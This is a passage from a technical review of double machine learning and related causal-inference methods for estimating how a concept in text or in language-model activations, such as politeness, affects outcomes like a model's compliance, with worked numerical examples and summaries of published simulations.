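Every term in the numerator is a product of two errors. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), and the bias becomes negligible next to the standard error. The outcome model's error, δℓ, can shrink more slowly if the politeness model's error, δm, shrinks faster: if δm shrinks as n^(−1/3), for example, δℓ only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/6). But unless θ is zero, δm must shrink faster than n^(−1/4) however good the outcome model is, because E[δm²] depends only on δm.

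Suppose n = 10,000, θ = 0.2, and m(X), V and ε each have mean zero and variance 1. Suppose also that every learned function has a root-mean-square error of 0.1. In the worst case for the naive estimate, the error in ĝ is fully correlated with m(X). The bias is then 0.1/2 = 0.05, and the standard error is 1/√20,000, or about 0.007. The interval is centered, on average, about seven standard errors from the true value, so it almost never contains it.

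If the errors in ℓ̂ and m̂ are fully correlated, the DML bias is (0.01 − 0.002)/1.01, or about 0.008, and the standard error is 1/√10,000 = 0.010. This standard error is larger than the naive one because DML uses only the variation in politeness that the controls do not predict.

A bias of 0.008 is much better than 0.05, but it is not negligible. It is four-fifths of a standard error, which lowers the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to about 88%. The reason is that 0.1 is exactly 10,000^(−1/4), and the theory requires errors that shrink faster than that. If they shrink as n^(−1/3) from the same starting point, coverage improves, though slowly:

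| Sample size | Nuisance error | Naive bias, in standard errors | DML bias, in standard errors | DML coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 7.1 | 0.79 | 88% |
| 100,000 | 0.046 | 10.4 | 0.54 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 15.2 | 0.37 | 93% |

The bias also depends on the correlation between the two errors. At n = 10,000, it would be −0.002 if the errors were uncorrelated and −0.012 if they were fully correlated with opposite signs.

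Errors of this size are hard to detect. In the example, a perfect model of politeness would explain 50% of its variance, and one with an error of 0.1 would explain 49.5%. A researcher who sees 49.5% on held-out data cannot know that the maximum is 50%.

### When the concept is present or absent

For a binary concept, the researcher can drop the assumption that the effect is the same for every text. Let g(1, X) and g(0, X) be the expected outcomes with and without the concept, and let m(X) be the probability that the concept is present. The doubly robust score is

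ψ = g(1, X) − g(0, X) + D(Y − g(1, X))/m(X) − (1 − D)(Y − g(0, X))/(1 − m(X)) − θ

The difference g(1, X) − g(0, X) is the outcome model's predicted effect. The two fractions correct that prediction using the model's errors on observed texts, with more weight on texts whose wording is unusual for their controls. Adding up the terms before the final θ gives one value per text. The estimate is the average of these values, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. Cross-fitting works as before.

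The homework logs described earlier show how the correction works. In those logs, the model complies with 90% of homework requests and 50% of others regardless of wording, so the true effect is zero. Suppose the outcome model ignores topic and predicts 82% compliance for polite requests and 58% for curt ones, a difference of 24 points. Among polite requests, actual compliance is 8 points above the prediction for homework and 32 points below it for other topics. The weights make homework and other topics each count for half, so the average error is −12. Among curt requests, the errors are +32 for homework and −8 for other topics, which average +12. The corrected estimate is therefore 24 − 12 − 12 = 0, which matches the true effect even though the outcome model was badly wrong.

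Ahrens and colleagues show that the error in the mean of this score is exactly the negative of the average product of two errors, one in the outcome model and one in the weights. The mean therefore has no error if either the outcome model or the weights are correct, which is why the score is called doubly robust.

This product also explains why randomisation helps so much. If the researcher decides by coin flip whether each reader sees the polite or the curt version, m(X) is one half by design and the weights contain no error. The outcome model then doesn't have to learn at any particular rate, and a poor one makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. A plain difference in means would also be valid, and the outcome model is useful mainly because it can narrow the interval.

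Chernozhukov and colleagues analyse two datasets that illustrate the contrast. The first comes from an experiment that randomly offered unemployed people a cash bonus for finding work. Across seven ways of learning the nuisance functions, with either two or five folds, the doubly robust estimates of the effect on log unemployment duration ranged from −0.073 to −0.085. That range is a third of the standard error of 0.036. The second dataset concerns eligibility for a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan. Employers do not assign eligibility at random. The estimated effect on household assets ranged from $6,830 to $8,105, a range of about one standard error.

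The residual-on-residual estimates for the 401(k) data were higher, from $7,717 to $9,247. When the effect differs between groups, this method gives most weight to the groups in which D varies most, so it can estimate a different quantity from the plain average effect.

### What each ingredient contributes

Ahrens and colleagues used the 401(k) data to test orthogonality and cross-fitting separately. They fitted models to 9,915 households and used the models to simulate eligibility and assets 10,000 times, with a true effect of about $6,889. They estimated the nuisance functions with random forests. They compared the doubly robust score, which is orthogonal, with two scores that are not, one using only the outcome model and one using only the weights.

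| Score | Cross-fitting | Bias | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | Yes | $47 | 94.5% |
| Doubly robust | No | $142 | 91.1% |
| Outcome model only | Yes | $595 | 83.4% |
| Outcome model only | No | $644 | 81.5% |
| Weights only | Yes | $756 | 85.1% |
| Weights only | No | $747 | 85.3% |

Most of the improvement here comes from orthogonality, and cross-fitting does little for the other two scores. Those scores also had an advantage, because their intervals used the true spread of the estimates across simulations, which a researcher would not know. For the doubly robust score without cross-fitting, coverage falls short mainly because the standard error is too small. With the true spread, coverage would have been 94.5%.

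Cross-fitting matters much more in a second simulation, which has 1,000 observations and 200 instruments (variables that can affect the outcome only through D). Every method used an orthogonal score. When boosted trees (many small decision trees built in sequence to make a prediction) were used without cross-fitting, none of the 1,000 intervals contained the true value. With cross-fitting, 96% did. Researchers cannot easily tell in advance which of the two biases will dominate, so they should guard against both.

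### Whether learners are accurate enough

The coverage guarantee depends on the learners' errors shrinking faster than n^(−1/4). For a function of d variables with β derivatives, the best rate that any method can guarantee is n^(−β/(2β + d)), which is fast enough only if β is more than half of d. This is a mild condition with two or three controls, but if the control is a text embedding with 768 dimensions, the function would need more than 384 derivatives. A proof that covers text controls therefore has to assume that the function is simpler than its number of inputs suggests.

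Such proofs exist for neural networks under assumptions of this kind. *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference* (2018) derives convergence rates for deep networks with ReLU activation and checks them against the conditions for valid intervals. *Optimal use of a black-box learner in semiparametric estimation* (2026) works with functions built up in steps that each have only a few inputs. This would fit a case where compliance depends on a request's embedding through a few summaries, such as topic and difficulty. The paper also applies under-smoothing, choosing a more flexible model than would be best for prediction. The extra variance tends to average out over many observations, while the bias from over-smoothing does not.

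Researchers usually don't know whether a real nuisance function has such a structure. Ahrens and colleagues also warn that many of the guarantees do not cover off-the-shelf learners with default settings. They cite work suggesting that random forests tuned in roughly the usual way may converge too slowly on high-dimensional data.

Their example with text controls shows how much the choice of learner can change the estimate. They used 258,352 observations to estimate how the reward for a task on Amazon's MTurk marketplace affects how long it takes to fill. The controls were hand-coded features of each task and embeddings of its text from DeBERTa, a language model. Twelve learners gave estimates from −3.9 to 2.1. Three versions of gradient boosting predicted held-out data far better than the rest, explaining about 85% of the variance in the outcome and 74% of the variance in the reward. Their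 estimates lay between −0.04 and −0.06. The three neural networks explained less than 4% of the variance in the outcome, and two of them produced the lowest and highest estimates.

A weighted average of the learners, with weights chosen for predictive accuracy, gave an estimate of −0.054 with a standard error of 0.020. All twelve 95% intervals contain that value, so they are consistent with one another, but those from the worst learners were too wide to be useful. Held-out accuracy, a by-product of cross-fitting, clearly identifies the worst learners here but cannot show that the best one is accurate enough.

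A small change in how the controls enter the model can also greatly change the estimate and its standard error. In the University of Oxford's lecture notes *Double Machine Learning*, regularised linear models of the 401(k) data gave an effect of $1,752 with a standard error of $3,653. Adding squared terms for age, income, education and family size changed the estimate to $8,722 and the standard error to $1,299.

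### When cross-fitting can be dropped

Cross-fitting trains each model on only part of the sample. A researcher with a few hundred texts may want to train on all of them instead, and theoretical results justify this for learners that cannot overfit much.

One case is a sparse linear model such as the lasso, which sets most coefficients to zero. Let s_g and s_m be the numbers of controls that matter for the outcome and for the concept. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that, ignoring logarithms, cross-fitting requires s_g·s_m to be much smaller than n, while reusing the data requires s_g² + s_m² to be much smaller than n. If n = 10,000 and five controls predict politeness, the number of controls that matter for compliance must be far below 2,000 with cross-fitting and far below 100 without it. *Adversarial Estimation of Riesz Representers* (2021) finds a similar difference between cross-fitting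 and reusing the data for a wider class of effects, in which a more general weighting function replaces 1/m(X).

The other case is a stable learner, whose predictions barely change when one observation changes. Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022), in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, prove that sample splitting is unnecessary if the learners are stable enough. Their main example is an average of many models, each trained on a random subset of the data. If each subset contains s of the n observations, each observation affects only a fraction s/n of the models.

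*Debiased Machine Learning with Many Cross-Fitting Folds* (2024) uses a similar stability condition to prove that DML remains valid with any number of folds, up to one per observation. A researcher with little data can therefore cross-fit while training each model on nearly the whole sample. The condition requires the influence of one observation to be smaller than n^(−1/2). Meeting it through the s/n bound would require subsets much smaller than √n, which is 100 texts when n = 10,000. Models trained on so few texts may be stable but too inaccurate.

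These results cover particular kinds of learner. Ahrens and colleagues report that, in simulations, DML with flexible learners performed about as well as the tailored methods when their conditions held, and better when they did not. Cross-fitting is therefore the safer default, especially if the researcher fine-tunes a language model on the study's own texts. In the MTurk example, Ahrens and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa separately for each fold, because fine-tuning on all the data would have brought the overfitting back.

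### What the theory assumes, and what it leaves to the researcher

A DML interval is valid in large samples under four main conditions:

- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among texts with the same controls, the concept must be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Liu, Liu and Xu (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*, note that this is typically untestable, although it holds by design in a randomised experiment. A missing control has the same effect as an error in both nuisance functions that never shrinks. If it left errors of 0.3 in the worked example, the bias would be 0.066 at any sample size.
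- **Overlap.** The concept must still vary among texts with the same controls. For a binary concept, this means that its probability stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. In the worked example, if V had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the same nuisance errors of 0.1 would cause a bias of 0.4, twice the true effect, with a standard error of only 0.07. Text embeddings that also encode the concept can come close to this.
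- **Independent units.** Texts, or clusters of texts, must be independent draws from the population, and the wording of one must not affect the outcome of another.
- **Fast enough learning.** The products of nuisance errors must shrink faster than n^(−1/2).

The researcher has to choose the estimand and the controls, because the theory does not supply them. Ahrens and colleagues stress that DML becomes useful only after the researcher has defined the estimand and understood the assumptions that connect it to the data. The choice of controls is part of that definition. If politeness makes requests longer, and length affects compliance, controlling for length removes part of the effect of politeness. Liu and colleagues restrict the controls to variables that the treatment does not affect.

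DML also treats Y and D as given, so its interval does not account for a judge's systematic errors or for uncertainty about a learned concept direction.

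## Estimating concept effects from naturally occurring text and activations

A researcher who has chat logs but cannot rerun the conversations must estimate the effect of politeness from the requests people happened to write. Double machine learning would use a politeness score as the treatment and the rest of the request as the controls. This is difficult because a description of the request detailed enough to serve as a control usually reveals how polite the request was.

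### Splitting an activation into a treatment and a control

*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) is for social scientists who want to know how one concept in a text, such as a respectful tone, affects its readers. It proposes separating that concept from the rest of the text inside a language model's activations.

In the first stage, the researcher learns the concept from pairs of texts that differ mainly in it, like the polite and curt requests. The researcher takes the top principal components of the differences in activations, usually one to ten, rather than the average difference. These components form the columns of a matrix U. The researcher then checks whether they account for most of the variation in the differences, whether two random halves of the pairs give similar components, and whether movement along them tracks ratings of the concept but not length, sentiment or another concept.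 If the results are poor, Sood advises reporting that this model has no usable direction for the concept and not claiming that any later estimate isolates it.

The second stage uses a separate set of naturally occurring texts. The researcher splits the activation a of each text into two parts:

Z = Uᵀa

R = a − UZ

Z is the concept coordinate, and R is the residual, meaning everything in the activation at right angles to the concept components. The controls are W = (X, R), where X stands for any other recorded variables. With a single component, the model is

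Y = θ₀Z + g₀(W) + ζ

Z = m₀(W) + V

This is the partially linear model with Z as the treatment and W as the controls, so the researcher can apply DML as before to estimate θ₀, the change in the outcome per unit of Z when R stays fixed. Sood describes this as a local effect that depends on the chosen model and components, not as the effect of respect in general.

The estimate has this meaning under four assumptions:

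- **Ignorability.** Among texts with the same W, the concept coordinate is as good as random.
- **Local linearity.** Over the range of the data, the expected outcome is close to θ₀Z + g₀(W).
- **Concept stability.** The outcome responds to natural differences in Z as it would to steering along the same components. This assumption links the estimate to the result of an experiment.
- **Overlap.** Z still varies among texts with the same W.

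Sood reports no experiment, so there is no evidence yet about whether real activations meet these assumptions or whether the intervals have the right coverage. The intervals also treat U as known, although U is estimated from a sample of pairs.

### A correction to the score

Sood's score is

ψ = (Z − m(W)) · (Y − g(W) − θ(Z − m(W)))

Sood states that its mean is insensitive to small errors in both g and m. With g₀ as the model defines it, this is true only of g. At the true functions, the second factor equals θ₀m₀(W) + ζ. Replace g₀ with g₀ + λk, or m₀ with m₀ + λh, and differentiate the mean of ψ at λ = 0:

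- in the direction of g: −E[k·V] = 0
- in the direction of m: −θ₀E[h·m₀(W)]

The second derivative is zero only if the concept has no effect or the error h is unrelated to m₀. Learners that shrink their predictions towards the average make errors related to m₀. The score becomes orthogonal if the first nuisance function is E[Y|W], the expected outcome given the controls alone, because the second factor is then ζ.

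In the earlier example, the true effect is 0.2, there are 10,000 texts, and m₀, V and the noise each have a variance of 1. Suppose the concept model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1, fully correlated with m₀, and the outcome function is exactly right. Using g₀ then gives an estimate of 0.178 in a large sample, about two standard errors too low. Using E[Y|W] gives 0.198.

The mistake in the definition may not cause bias in practice, because the natural reading of Sood's procedure is to train a model to predict Y from W, which estimates E[Y|W]. The bias appears if a researcher follows the definition literally and subtracts a preliminary estimate of the concept's effect from Y before training.

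### What the residual controls for

Sood warns that part of the concept's effect may come through R, just as politeness can have part of its effect by making a request longer. Holding R fixed then gives only the direct effect, which may be smaller than the full effect the researcher wants to estimate.

Controlling for R can also create bias. Suppose the outcome is user satisfaction at the end of a chat. Urgent users write shorter requests and end up less satisfied. Politeness makes requests longer. Among requests of equal length, the polite ones then tend to come from more urgent users, so controlling for length makes the estimated effect of politeness on satisfaction too low.

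Whether the text contains all the confounders depends on the outcome. If the outcome is a model's answer and the model sees only the text, a hidden trait of the user can affect the answer only through the text. But if the outcome is the user's own satisfaction rating, the user's mood can affect both the wording and the rating. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025) point out in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* that many annotated datasets avoid this problem because the annotators receive texts at random.

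The researcher also has to decide which features belong to the concept. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, contrast two treatments in a passage about the Hong Kong protests. Adding an argument about American commitments to Hong Kong leaves the surrounding text unchanged, so that text can serve as a control. Changing the passage's ideological orientation, by contrast, necessarily changes its rhetoric, framing and content, so those features are part of the treatment. They recommend defining the treatment broadly enough to include everything that must change with it. By that rule, greetings and softened commands are part of politeness, while the topic of the request is a control.

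### When the controls predict the concept

Even well-chosen controls can leave too little variation in the concept. In Sood's method, Z and R are at right angles, but this does not make them statistically independent. For example, if two coordinates of an activation always rise and fall together, and the concept direction is the first, then R contains the second and predicts Z perfectly.

Rich text embeddings come close to this. Feldman and colleagues grouped texts by whether a target feature was strong or weak, and found that ordinary embeddings predicted a held-out text's group almost perfectly. They used only the top and bottom fifths of the feature's range, which makes the groups easier to tell apart.

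In the earlier example, where the variance of V was cut to 0.01, nuisance errors of 0.1 caused a bias of 0.4. The estimate is then 0.6 for a true effect of 0.2, and the reported standard error of about 0.07 gives an interval from 0.46 to 0.74, which excludes the true effect.

That standard error is smaller than the 0.10 the researcher would get with perfect nuisance functions, because half of the variation in the politeness residual is prediction error that the formula treats as real variation in politeness. The usual check on the learners would not reveal the problem, since the politeness model explains 98% of the variance on held-out texts and a perfect model would explain 99%. To reduce the bias to a fifth of a standard error, the researcher would need to reduce the nuisance errors from 0.1 to about 0.016.

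A high held-out score for the concept model should therefore worry the researcher, who should report the share of the concept's variance that remains after adjustment (2% in this example) alongside the interval.

Overlap can fail in the data even if it holds for the true confounders. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) traces this to the many redundant features in text, which enlarge the set of controls without adding information about confounding. Neubrander and colleagues similarly state that overlap vanishes when a representation predicts the concept better than the true confounders allow. In the homework logs, topic alone predicts politeness correctly 80% of the time. A representation that predicts it correctly 99% of the time must be using something other than topic, probably the polite words themselves. In a real study, the researcher doesn't know that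 the limit is 80%.

Restoring overlap means discarding information from the controls, at the risk of discarding a confounder with it.

### Keeping what predicts the outcome

In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) train a language model to predict the outcome separately for texts with and without the concept. They then use each text's two predicted outcomes, one with the concept and one without it, as the only controls.

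In the homework logs, both predictions would be 0.9 for a homework request and 0.5 for any other request. The pair identifies the topic but discards the polite wording, so polite and curt requests occur at every value. The probability of politeness is also much easier to learn from two numbers than from an embedding with hundreds of dimensions.

The method estimates a concept's effect among texts that have the concept, holding fixed any features that depend on both the concept and other content. It assumes that the text contains all the common causes, that the confounding content doesn't determine the concept, and that readers perceive the concept as the writer intended.

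Gui and Veitch tested the intervals on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. In eight settings, each run 100 times, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true effect between 57% and 87% of the time. Intervals from the outcome predictions alone covered it at most 2% of the time. Gui and Veitch suspect that coverage fell below 95% because the outcome model was not accurate enough. The model for curt texts must also predict outcomes for polite texts, though it was trained only on curt ones. Its accuracy on held-out curt texts is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on polite ones.

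They also estimated the effect of politeness in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. In the raw data, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, they were 20.0 points more likely, with an interval from 17.1 to 22.9. That interval is probably too narrow, given the coverage in the simulations.

Gui and Veitch also train the language model to predict the concept, so that it doesn't lose information about confounding. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this training tends to keep the concept in the representation, which brings the overlap problem back.

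In their own method, an open language model either writes each text or repeats an existing one word for word. The researcher saves the model's internal representation of the text and shows the text to a randomly chosen reader. A neural network compresses the representation into a deconfounder while learning to predict the reader's response, with separate outputs for texts with and without the concept. After training the network, the researcher uses different data to estimate the probability that a text contains the concept, given its deconfounder. The doubly robust score combines the predicted responses and these probabilities to estimate the effect and its confidence interval.

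The main assumption is separability, which requires that the other features that affect readers neither determine the concept nor change when the concept changes. Imai and Nakamura simulated responses to 4,000 generated biographies of politicians. When the concept was a military background and the confounders were a topic and the overall sentiment, coverage was close to 95% even with strong confounding. When they defined the concept and the confounder by overlapping topics, coverage fell well below 95% for every method. All the simulations reused a single set of texts and redrew only the noise in the responses, so the coverage figures don't account for the variation from sampling new texts.

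Two methods gave very different estimates in a real experiment where people rated biographies of congressional candidates from 0 to 100. Imai and Nakamura estimated that a military background added 4.9 points (interval 1.9 to 8.6), while Gui and Veitch's method gave 45.7 points (interval 33.7 to 57.7). For Gui and Veitch's method, every estimated probability of the concept was below 1% or above 99%, a clear sign that overlap failed. The formula for Imai and Nakamura's interval treats the 5,291 ratings as independent, but each person rated up to four biographies and there were only 1,246 biographies, so clustering could make the true uncertainty larger.

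Imai and Nakamura suggest two checks on separability. The researcher can plot the estimated probabilities of the concept and look for values near 0 or 1. The researcher can also have a person or a language model change only the concept in each text, collect new responses, and see whether the estimate stays the same. The second check is more direct but requires new data.

Both methods treat the concept as present or absent, whereas Sood's coordinate is continuous. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, which extends the deconfounder to images, also assumes that the researcher has defined and observed the concept in advance. A direction learned from examples does not satisfy this assumption without further work.

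If overlap is weak, the researcher can estimate the effect of changing how likely a concept is to appear. This requires less overlap than comparing texts that always contain the concept with texts that never do. Nakamura and Imai take this approach when they extend the deconfounder to concepts that appear at different points in a text, where earlier sentences may nearly determine what comes next. Their intervals reached nominal coverage in simulations.

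### Removing the concept from the controls

A more direct approach is to remove the concept from the text or its embedding before adjusting. Neubrander and colleagues prove that deletion masking, which deletes the parts of the text that express the concept, preserves overlap. They also describe a looser version for language models that replaces those parts instead. Masking suits concepts expressed in specific words, such as "please" and "thank you", but is harder to apply to a tone that runs through a whole message.

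Feldman and colleagues remove the concept from an embedding by predicting each dimension from the concept label and keeping only the part the label doesn't predict. A simpler version drops the embedding's first principal component, which tends to contain most of the information about the concept.

They also bound the bias that remains. Let L be the most that the expected outcome can change per unit of change in the other features of the text. Let δ be the largest remaining difference in those features between texts with and without the concept, once the controls are equal. δ is a Wasserstein distance, the average distance one distribution would have to move to match the other. Then

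|bias| ≤ 2Lδ

The proof in their appendix gives the tighter bound Lδ. Researchers cannot directly use either version to widen a confidence interval, because they don't observe the other features separately and so cannot measure L or δ.

The simulations used 300 texts from each of three datasets: comments at city council meetings, political advertisements and Reddit posts. Three language models wrote 607,500 replies while being steered with SAE features, using nine features per model and dataset and 25 steering strengths. For each feature, the simulations compared replies in the top and bottom fifths of measured intensity, using simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5.

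| Controls | Average absolute error in the effect (truth = 5) |
|---|---|
| Full embedding | 3.9 to 4.3 |
| Embedding with the concept predicted out of each dimension | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Embedding without its first principal component | 1.0 to 1.2 |

The ranges cover the three language models and include only features that responded well to steering. The main analysis excluded features that responded poorly. On those features, the dimension-by-dimension method sometimes failed badly. Its average error for one model was 379, compared with 0.8 for the method that drops the first component.

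Feldman and colleagues report bias and root-mean-square error but not interval coverage. The remaining errors are large enough to affect coverage. If an estimate is off by 1.2, its 95% interval excludes the true value unless the standard error is above about 0.6.

The simulations also favour the method, because their outcomes depend on the same cleaned embeddings that the method uses as controls. In real text, removing everything that the concept predicts can also remove the confounding information. Suppose polite requests are ten words longer on average, each word raises the compliance score by 0.01, and politeness itself raises it by 0.2. If we predict length from politeness and keep only the remainder, that remainder has the same average in both groups. Adjusting linearly for it leaves the estimate at 0.3, the raw difference between the groups. Here L is 0.01 and δ is 10, so the bias of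 0.1 equals Lδ.

The simulations could not reveal this problem because the cleaned embeddings had nearly the same averages in both groups, which left almost no confounding to remove when the outcome was a linear function of the embeddings. Neubrander and colleagues regard methods that erase a concept from a representation as natural candidates for causal adjustment, but any that work by equalising the group averages have the same weakness.

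### Bounding what the controls miss

A researcher can ask how much missing information would overturn the result, instead of searching for perfect controls. Lin and colleagues do this for a concept's "isolated effect", which is its average effect when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without the concept.

They adjust for some representation of the rest of the text and bound the bias from whatever the representation omits:

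|bias| ≤ σ·ν·C_Y·C_D

The researcher estimates the first two quantities from the data. σ² is the mean squared error of the outcome model, and ν², which grows as overlap gets worse, is the mean squared weight in the doubly robust score. The researcher must choose C_Y and C_D, which describe how much the omitted information would improve the outcome model and the weights. The robustness value, the size of the estimate divided by σν, is how large the product of C_Y and C_D must be before the effect could be zero.

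Suppose the estimated effect is 12 percentage points and σ is 0.4. If half the texts have the concept at every value of the controls, ν is 2 and the robustness value is 0.15. If the controls predict the concept so well that its probability is always 1% or 99%, ν is about 10 and the robustness value is 0.03. A richer representation lowers σ but usually raises ν, so adding detail can lower the robustness value. Lin and colleagues call this the trade-off between fidelity and overlap.

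They tested the approach on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs and compared the estimates with the result of a clinical trial. They represented the posts in many ways, including word categories, embeddings and attributes extracted by a language model. Almost all the point estimates had the same sign as the trial result, but every 95% interval contained both the trial result and zero. The MPNet embedding had by far the worst overlap, and compressing it to 200 dimensions helped.

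To judge whether a robustness value was large, they removed information they knew to be relevant and measured how much was lost. Dropping categories such as exercise, or masking the drug names and body weights, did not reduce the lower bound on the effect to zero. They conclude that the estimate is robust but noisy. The bound applies only to the point estimate, and sampling error alone made the sign of the effect uncertain. To account for both omitted information and sampling error, a researcher needs a confidence interval around the bounds.

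Choosing the representation with the highest robustness value is also risky. The estimated effect is in the numerator, so this favours large estimates.

Researchers need to check overlap for each representation of the rest of the text. Lin and colleagues consider overlap plausible because any such representation is incomplete, but the embeddings that Feldman and colleagues used were also incomplete and still predicted the concept almost perfectly.

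| Method | Controls | Main condition | Evidence on 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sood | Activation without the concept components | The concept is as good as random given the residual, and still varies | None |
| Gui and Veitch | Two predicted outcomes | The outcome model is accurate for texts with and without the concept | 57–87% coverage in simulations |
| Imai and Nakamura | Deconfounder learned from a model's internal representation | The concept can change while the confounders stay fixed | Near 95% when the condition holds, poor when it fails |
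| Feldman and colleagues | Embedding with the concept removed | Little confounding remains after removal | Bias and error only |
| Lin and colleagues | Any representation, with a bound for what it omits | The researcher can judge how much it omits | Wide intervals in the drug study, all containing the trial result |

### When a pretrained representation is a valid control

Adjustment is easier when the text contains the confounders but not the treatment. For example, a researcher might study whether a safety instruction in the system prompt makes a model refuse more often, when operators tend to add the instruction for certain kinds of user request. The researcher can adjust for an embedding of the user's request, which doesn't contain the instruction.

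Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, work out when adjusting for a pre-trained representation of the text gives a valid confidence interval. The representation must be sufficient, meaning that adjusting for it gives the same average effect as adjusting for the full text. Overlap must hold, and the learners' estimates of the nuisance functions from the representation must converge quickly enough as the sample grows.

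The last condition rules out some common learners. A network's internal representation is defined only up to an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation, because the next layer can undo the transformation. A function that depends on three coordinates before a rotation will generally depend on every coordinate afterwards. We therefore have no reason to expect the sparsity that justifies the lasso, or the additive structure that would help methods such as random forests, which split on one coordinate at a time.

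A rotation preserves smoothness and intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions along which the data really vary. Schulte and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 12 for 1,024-coordinate representations of chest X-rays. Even with 12 dimensions, the nuisance function would need more than six derivatives. They therefore also assume that the function is built up from simpler ones, each with more than half as many derivatives as inputs. Under these assumptions, they prove that DML with suitable neural networks gives valid intervals in large samples.

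Their experimental results are consistent with the argument about rotations. They used BERT embeddings of film reviews as controls and simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on the review's sentiment. DML with ordinary linear models was nearly unbiased, while DML with the lasso or random forests had a strong negative bias. With more complex confounding in the X-ray data, a neural network also did well. The film-review comparison used only five simulations, which is enough to detect a large bias but not to measure coverage.

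*DoubleLingo* (Veljanovski and Wood-Doughty, 2024) studies the same kind of problem using data from a randomised trial, subsampled so that the text becomes a confounder. Across 100 subsamples, DML with language-model embeddings had an average relative error of about 10%, compared with 21% without adjustment. The paper reports errors but not coverage, and describes treatments within the text as an open problem.

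They also try to check the learning rate by measuring how fast the error in the estimated effect falls as the sample grows. They compare this rate with n^(−1/4), which is the rate required of the nuisance functions, but the effect estimate should converge at n^(−1/2). A fast rate for the effect at four sample sizes does not establish that the nuisance functions converge fast enough.

The argument about rotations also applies to Sood's residual, which is a model's activation with a few directions removed. A lasso or random forest is hard to justify there, even if it predicts reasonably well. Linear models without a sparsity penalty and neural networks are better choices, but neither can restore variation in the concept that the residual has already explained.

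## Accounting for a concept direction that was itself learned

Learning a politeness direction from examples adds a source of error that perfect controls wouldn't remove, because a different set of examples would have given a different direction and so a different effect. Double machine learning doesn't account for this error, because the direction is part of the definition of the effect, not a nuisance function.

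Suppose a model's output is the sum of two activations, a₁ + a₂, and the true concept direction is the first coordinate. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the output by 1. If the learned direction tilts towards the second coordinate by an angle φ, the same step raises the output by cos φ + sin φ, which is 1.16 for a tilt of 10 degrees. Errors in the nuisance functions don't change the effect being estimated, but the tilt does, so a study with an orthogonal score would get a valid interval for 1.16 rather than 1. Sood's pipeline has this limitation because it treats the learned components as fixed.

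### Two effects to estimate

Let û be the learned direction, scaled to length 1, and let u* be the direction that the same recipe would give with unlimited examples. The effect of steering along a direction u at strength α is

θ(u) = E[F(H + αu) − F(H)]

The first possible target is θ(û), the effect of the direction the researcher learned. Once computed, û is a fixed vector, so the researcher can get a valid interval in the usual way from held-out prompts that were not used to learn it. The interval from 7 to 17 points in the politeness study is of this kind. Such an interval suits a claim about a particular vector that other people can download and use.

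The second target is θ(u*), the effect of the direction that the recipe would produce from unlimited examples. A researcher needs this target to make a claim about the concept or the recipe, such as "the average difference between polite and curt requests at this layer raises compliance". It still depends on the recipe, which includes the population of pairs, the layer, the token position and the extraction method.

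### The added variance

Suppose the researcher steers with û on m new prompts and gets the estimate θ̂. Its error relative to the second target has two parts:

θ̂ − θ(u*) = [θ̂ − θ(û)] + [θ(û) − θ(u*)]

The first part comes from the choice of test prompts and the second from the choice of training examples. If the two sets are independent, the first part averages zero whatever û turns out to be, so the parts are uncorrelated and their variances add. For small errors in the direction, the second part is approximately ∇θᵀ(û − u*), where ∇θ lists how fast the effect changes with each coordinate of the direction. Therefore

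Var(θ̂) ≈ σ²/m + ∇θᵀ · Cov(û) · ∇θ

where σ² is the variance of the effect across prompts. The second term shrinks as the number of training examples grows, but adding test prompts does nothing to it.

The term also vanishes if the errors in û lie in directions that don't affect the outcome, or if ∇θ points along u*. In the second case, small errors in û have no first-order effect because û has a fixed length, which puts them at right angles to u*. If the output in the earlier example were a₁ alone, a tilt of 10 degrees would change the effect only from 1 to 0.985.

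### An example with 4,096 dimensions

Suppose the activations have 4,096 coordinates and the true average difference between polite and curt requests has length 1. Each pair's difference also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every coordinate. The average over 100 pairs has a noise variance of 0.01/100 per coordinate, which adds up to a squared length of 0.41. The expected cosine between the learned and true directions is then about

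1/√(1 + 0.41) = 0.84

With 1,000 pairs the squared length of the noise falls to 0.041 and the cosine rises to 0.98.

This amount of noise is realistic. For most of the behaviours Braun tested, the vector computed from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the reference vector. If the pairs are independent, correcting for the overlap with the reference vector lowers that 0.9 to about 0.87.

Suppose the effect is proportional to the step, and a step of length 1 along u* raises compliance by 12 points. A step of the same length along the most effective direction in the space would raise it by 60.

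| Pairs | Cosine with u* | Average effect of û, in points | Standard deviation across sets of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 10.1 | 0.5 |
| 250 | 0.93 | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 11.8 | 0.2 |

The estimated effect varies little between sets of pairs, even where the cosine similarity is low, because the noise is spread over 4,096 dimensions and the effect depends on only one combination of them. With 100 pairs and 400 test requests, the variance of the learned direction raises the standard error only from 2.58 to 2.63 points.

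The larger problem is that the estimated effect is too small on average. Noise makes up part of û's length, so scaling û to length 1 shrinks its component along the true concept direction. The variance formula leaves this out because it keeps only first-order terms. The second-order term is tiny for each coordinate, but these terms add up over 4,096 coordinates.

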